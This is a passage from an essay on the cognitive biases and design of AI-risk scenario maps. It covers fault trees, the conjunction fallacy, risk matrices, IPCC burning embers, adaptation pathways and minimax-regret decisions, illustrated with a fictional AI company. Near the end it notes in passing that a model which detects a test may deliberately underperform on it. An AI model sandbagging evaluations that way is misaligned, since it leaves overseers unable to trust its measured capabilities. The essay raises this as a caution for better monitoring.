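The "correct" share is what people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and "other" combined. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as everybody else. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved only a sixth. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

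People might make this mistake because they can't think of the missing causes, because they assign those causes to the branches shown, or because they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, and their results mainly support the first.

In a second experiment, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. An AI fault tree that leaves out a route to catastrophe could therefore make catastrophe look less likely. A catch-all branch like Barrett and Baum's may not help much, since the students' tree had one too. Naming the omissions should work better, because the students who saw the names of the first three branches attributed 39% of failures to those branches.

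In the 1978 experiments, people also judged a branch to be more important when it was drawn as two separate branches. A mapmaker who draws five kinds of AI takeover and one kind of misuse may unintentionally make misuse look minor.

### Stories that seem too likely

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, and 245 students. Each person judged how likely an outcome was in the following year, either by itself or together with a possible cause.

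| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

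The forecasters thought the invasion story was more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, although a suspension could have happened for many other reasons. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none had a chance to notice the contradiction.

*AI 2027* is far more detailed than any of these stories, and each step is a good reason to expect the next, which makes it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge likelihood from scenarios also favour outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps over those that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a story with five steps that are each 80% likely has a 33% chance of coming true. If ten independent accidents each have a 4% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 34%. The story would probably seem much more likely, even though the two chances are almost equal.

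The multiple-stage fallacy has the opposite effect, but it arises when people multiply estimates for each stage. The forecasters judged the story as a whole. Someone assessing an AI scenario could use both methods and treat a large gap between the answers as a reason to trust neither.

Spelling out the logic can help. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students two arguments about which of two bets was better, 76% recognised the correct argument. A similar argument worked much less well when the question was about a woman's job and politics and included a vivid description of her. Adding the caption "each detail lowers the probability" may therefore have little effect when a scenario is full of scheming characters.

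Even a single event can seem more likely because it is easy to picture. Slovic and colleagues report that people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. The participants' estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in newspapers, even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. Newspapers may also cover what their readers already fear, so the correlation doesn't prove that the coverage caused the error.

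Talking about a remote danger can make it easier to imagine. The leaders of recombinant DNA research, a field whose scientists met at Asilomar in 1975, soon regretted publicising its hypothetical risks. According to one account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people came to assume that the laboratories were "full of raging beasts". Advocates of AI safety could have the same effect by publicising a vivid extinction scenario.

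It is just as possible to underestimate an outcome because it is hard to picture. How easily someone can picture an outcome is poor evidence of its likelihood either way. People who lived on flood plains, for example, tended to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. No one remembers an AI takeover, so without scenarios people may give it too little weight.

### What scenario planning changes

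Planners usually write several scenarios so that no single story dominates. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested the method on 252 graduate management students and found that it reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Halden's board would show this bias if it released a model described as having "a 90% chance of no break-in" but held back one described as having "a 10% chance of a break-in".

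Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. That result is weaker because the students rated the quality of their own decisions, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) note in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

Phadnis and colleagues studied working experts, including transport executives and government planners, who were advising American agencies on what to build for the next 30 years. Each expert read one scenario, spent a morning discussing it with a group, and judged how useful each investment would be in that future. The groups then compared their results.

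By the end of the day, the experts at a state transport department had changed 55% of their judgements, and those at a port had changed 69%. But average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. In two earlier studies of students, scenarios lowered confidence in one and raised it in the other.

After considering only one scenario, the experts tended to shift their opinions towards investments that suited it. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if the group had found it wasteful. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* may similarly come to prefer policies that would work in that scenario. Experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had been certain of at the start, so a scenario may have the least effect on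 the people who most need to reconsider.

In a third workshop, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and making more flexible commitments, such as setting money aside. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after they saw several scenarios. Carlsmith's proposal to "build the brakes" is also a flexible commitment, and might gain support in the same way. The workshop didn't test whether the benefits of flexibility outweighed its drawbacks, so we can't tell whether the experts' new choices were better. None of the workshops had a control group, so some of the changes may have come from spending a day talking with other experts.

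The scenarios depend on what their writers have recently seen or heard. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes experiments with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Participants who first encountered real but biased views of the business world imagined quite different futures. The opening speaker at an AI workshop could therefore influence which branches appear on the map.

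### When ratings reverse the order

A risk matrix is a grid that rates each danger by its likelihood and severity. Wolters Kluwer, a business software company, criticises the matrix in a British aviation safety guide, drawing on a 2008 analysis by the risk researcher Tony Cox. The guide multiplies the two ranks, which implies that the results can show one danger to be exactly twice as risky as another, but ranks show only order. Cox also described "range compression", in which dangers of very different sizes get the same rating.

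A matrix can even rank dangers in the wrong order. Halden might count a likelihood of 50% or more, or damage of $50 million or more, as high. A danger gets a low rating if it is high on neither scale and a medium rating if it is high on one.

| Danger | Chance this year | Damage | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customers' data | 40% | $40 million | $16 million | Low |
| Fraud with AI-written invoices | 60% | $10 million | $6 million | Medium |
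| Theft of an old model | 10% | $60 million | $6 million | Medium |

The leak has by far the largest average loss but the lowest rating. Halden would do better to rank the dangers at random, because that would sometimes put the leak first. Cox showed that this problem can arise when frequent dangers tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI dangers may well follow that pattern, from everyday fraud to a takeover.

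MIRI rates the risk of war as "High" under two government responses, a US National Project and Threat of Sabotage, so a reader can't tell whether one carries three times the risk of the other.

### Risk by degree of warming

Climate scientists have spent more than twenty years improving the "burning embers" diagram of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which grades risks using columns that change colour as global temperature rises. The first version, in 2001, had five columns, including one for the risk to threatened systems such as coral reefs and one for the risk of large single events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

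Like a capability line, the diagram has no dates. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues explain in *Burning Embers* that the scientists chose temperature as its scale because they could relate it to studies of climate damage and to concentrations of greenhouse gases. As a result, the diagram can't show the speed of warming, even though slower warming gives people more time to adapt. The scientists also avoided green in case people thought the lowest level of risk was safe.

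Each colour now has a definition, which Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC “burning embers”*, set out:

| Colour | Level of risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists can't detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | They can do both, with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
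| Purple | Very high | Impacts are severe, the danger is irreversible or persistent, and people have limited ability to adapt |

At first, the relevant IPCC chapter team read the research and agreed in meetings where the diagram's colours should change, but it kept no systematic record of how it decided. Critics questioned whether other experts would have put the changes in the same places. For the next report, a team with only two of the original members reassessed the risks, and after much debate the report appeared without an updated diagram.

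The IPCC has since introduced a more formal method. Each expert first estimates alone the temperatures at which a risk starts and finishes moving from one level to the next. The group then compares and discusses the estimates, and repeats the process over several rounds. Each change of colour also gets a confidence level. ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *IPCC review reveals climate impacts occur at lower temperatures than previously thought* reports a further recommendation to have an independent moderator anonymise the estimates and to publish the procedure in advance.

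Marbaix and colleagues put all the embers into one database. Leaving out cases with a high level of adaptation, they found that half of the assessed risks rise from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2–2.3°C of warming. They also found that some chapters hardly explain why a colour changes where it does.

AI maps have nothing comparable. Turchin and Denkenberger judged for themselves where risk peaks, and Carlsmith left others to find the edge of the safety range. Experts could now draw an ember for AI hacking, using METR's time horizon as the scale. The incidents of 2026 would help them place the change from white to yellow, because investigators traced real break-ins to particular models. Placing the change to red would be mostly guesswork, but the experts could still make their estimates separately, state their confidence and publish their reasons.

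They would also have to update the diagram much more often than the IPCC does, because AI time horizons double within months. IPCC reports are years apart, and the IPCC has generally raised its estimate of the risk at a given temperature with each one.

### Where each policy stops working

An ember shows how danger grows but not what to do about it. An adaptation pathway map, another tool from climate planning, shows how long each policy will work. It looks like a metro map in which each line is a policy. The line runs along a scale such as sea-level rise and ends where the policy no longer meets its goal. Planners have to switch to another policy before that point.

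To find that point, the planners first choose a standard, such as no more than one flood a century. They use models to estimate how far the sea can rise before the policy fails to meet it. If a town's sea wall will work until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, and a new barrier takes 15 years to build, the town has to start building before the rise passes 35 centimetres.

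Halden could draw a similar map, with METR's time horizon in place of sea level:

| Policy | Works up to a horizon of | Time needed to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and account checks | 16 hours | Already in place |
| Sales only to vetted customers | 64 hours | 6 months |
| Internal use at a secure site | Unknown | 18 months |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double about 1.7 times while Halden prepares to vet its customers, so the company has to start preparing when the horizon reaches about 5 hours (16 ÷ 2^1.7 ≈ 5). If horizons double only every seven months, as METR had found earlier, Halden can wait until the horizon reaches about 9 hours. So even though the map has no dates, the company needs to forecast how fast horizons will grow to know when to start.

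The sea rises 20 centimetres gradually, but the horizon of Halden's next model could jump from 4 hours to 12, leaving too little time for the change. The company should therefore estimate a model's horizon before training it, and start preparing if the estimate is above 5 hours.

Most if-then commitments specify a threshold and a measure to take when it is reached. A pathway map also shows the time needed to prepare and the point at which the new measure will stop working.

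### Choosing without probabilities

A map without probabilities can still help Halden's board decide whether to release its new model. The company's safety range may be wide enough to include the model or too narrow to include it. The board doesn't know how likely each case is, but it can estimate the losses in each, including harm to other people.

One way to use those estimates is to compare regrets. The regret of an action is how much more it loses than the best action would have lost in the same circumstances. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. All the figures below are in millions of dollars:

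| | Wide safety range | Narrow safety range | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | Loss 0, regret 0 | Loss 100, regret 70 | 70 |
| **Wait** | Loss 30, regret 30 | Loss 30, regret 0 | 30 |

By this rule, Halden should wait. But if a rival would take most of its customers while a safe model sat unused, the loss from waiting in the first column might be 80 instead of 30. The largest regret from waiting would then be 80, against 70 from deploying, so by the same rule the board should deploy. A board that wanted only to avoid the largest loss would still wait, because it could lose at most 80 by waiting and 100 by deploying.

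The rule depends on probability more than it seems to. With two actions and two possible cases, it gives the same answer as treating each case as 50% likely. Adding an option can also produce odd results. Suppose a director adds "release without safeguards" to the original table. This would earn an extra 60 if the range is wide and lose 200 if it is narrow. The largest regret becomes 170 for the new option, 90 for waiting and 70 for deploying. Under the rule, the board should now deploy instead of waiting, because of an option it would never choose.

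The table is more reliable for finding the probability at which the decision changes. With the original losses, waiting has the lower average loss if the chance of a narrow range is above 30%. With the higher loss for waiting, that threshold is 53%. Directors who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above 30%.

The table is less useful when one of the losses is human extinction. Unless waiting also risks extinction, it will always come out as the better choice if the board enters a large enough number for that loss, so the result depends almost entirely on the number the board chose.

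### Influence and better decisions

Some of these maps have reached policymakers. US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and the British government produced its own scenarios for policymakers. But this is weak evidence that the maps influenced decisions. President Trump still rejected an AI slowdown in 2026, and nobody outside the government can tell whether *AI 2027* affected any other decision.

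*AI 2027* also drew on wargames, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. Wargames can reveal moves that the writers hadn't considered. They helped shape the map, but that doesn't show that the map helps anyone make decisions.

The evidence from other fields is often no better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations, but it calls such examples anecdotal. Nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario, or whether that would have been worse.

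The burning embers diagram may have had a larger influence. Zommers and colleagues write that IPCC reports informed the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming "well below 2 °C". The reports also contained much other evidence, so it is hard to say how much the diagram contributed.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI scenario maps improve decisions. A government could run one by giving half of a group of officials a map and the other half the same facts in plain text. The officials would then forecast AI developments over the next six months and choose between policies, with the same options worded differently for different people. After six months, the government would know which half had made better forecasts and which had been less affected by the wording, but it would take longer to learn whether the policies they chose were wise.

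Until someone runs such a test, the best guide to designing a map is evidence of the mistakes readers make and the practice of climate planners. A useful map has signposts that people can observe in time to act, unlike the fork in CFG's Take-Off scenario. A rise in a model's success rate at breaking into test networks would be a better signpost, though a model that detects the test may perform below its ability.

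Each threshold should also have a specific action attached, with a person responsible for it and enough time to carry it out. "The head of security starts vetting customers at 5 hours" is more useful to Halden's staff than "Reconsider safeguards at 16 hours" because it gives them a definite task and a deadline.

The map should list its omissions, since readers of the car trees largely overlooked whatever had no branch of its own. Halden's pathway map leaves out theft of the model, the actions of rival companies and the benefits customers lose while they wait. If these omissions were printed beside the lines, a director would be more likely to ask about them before voting.
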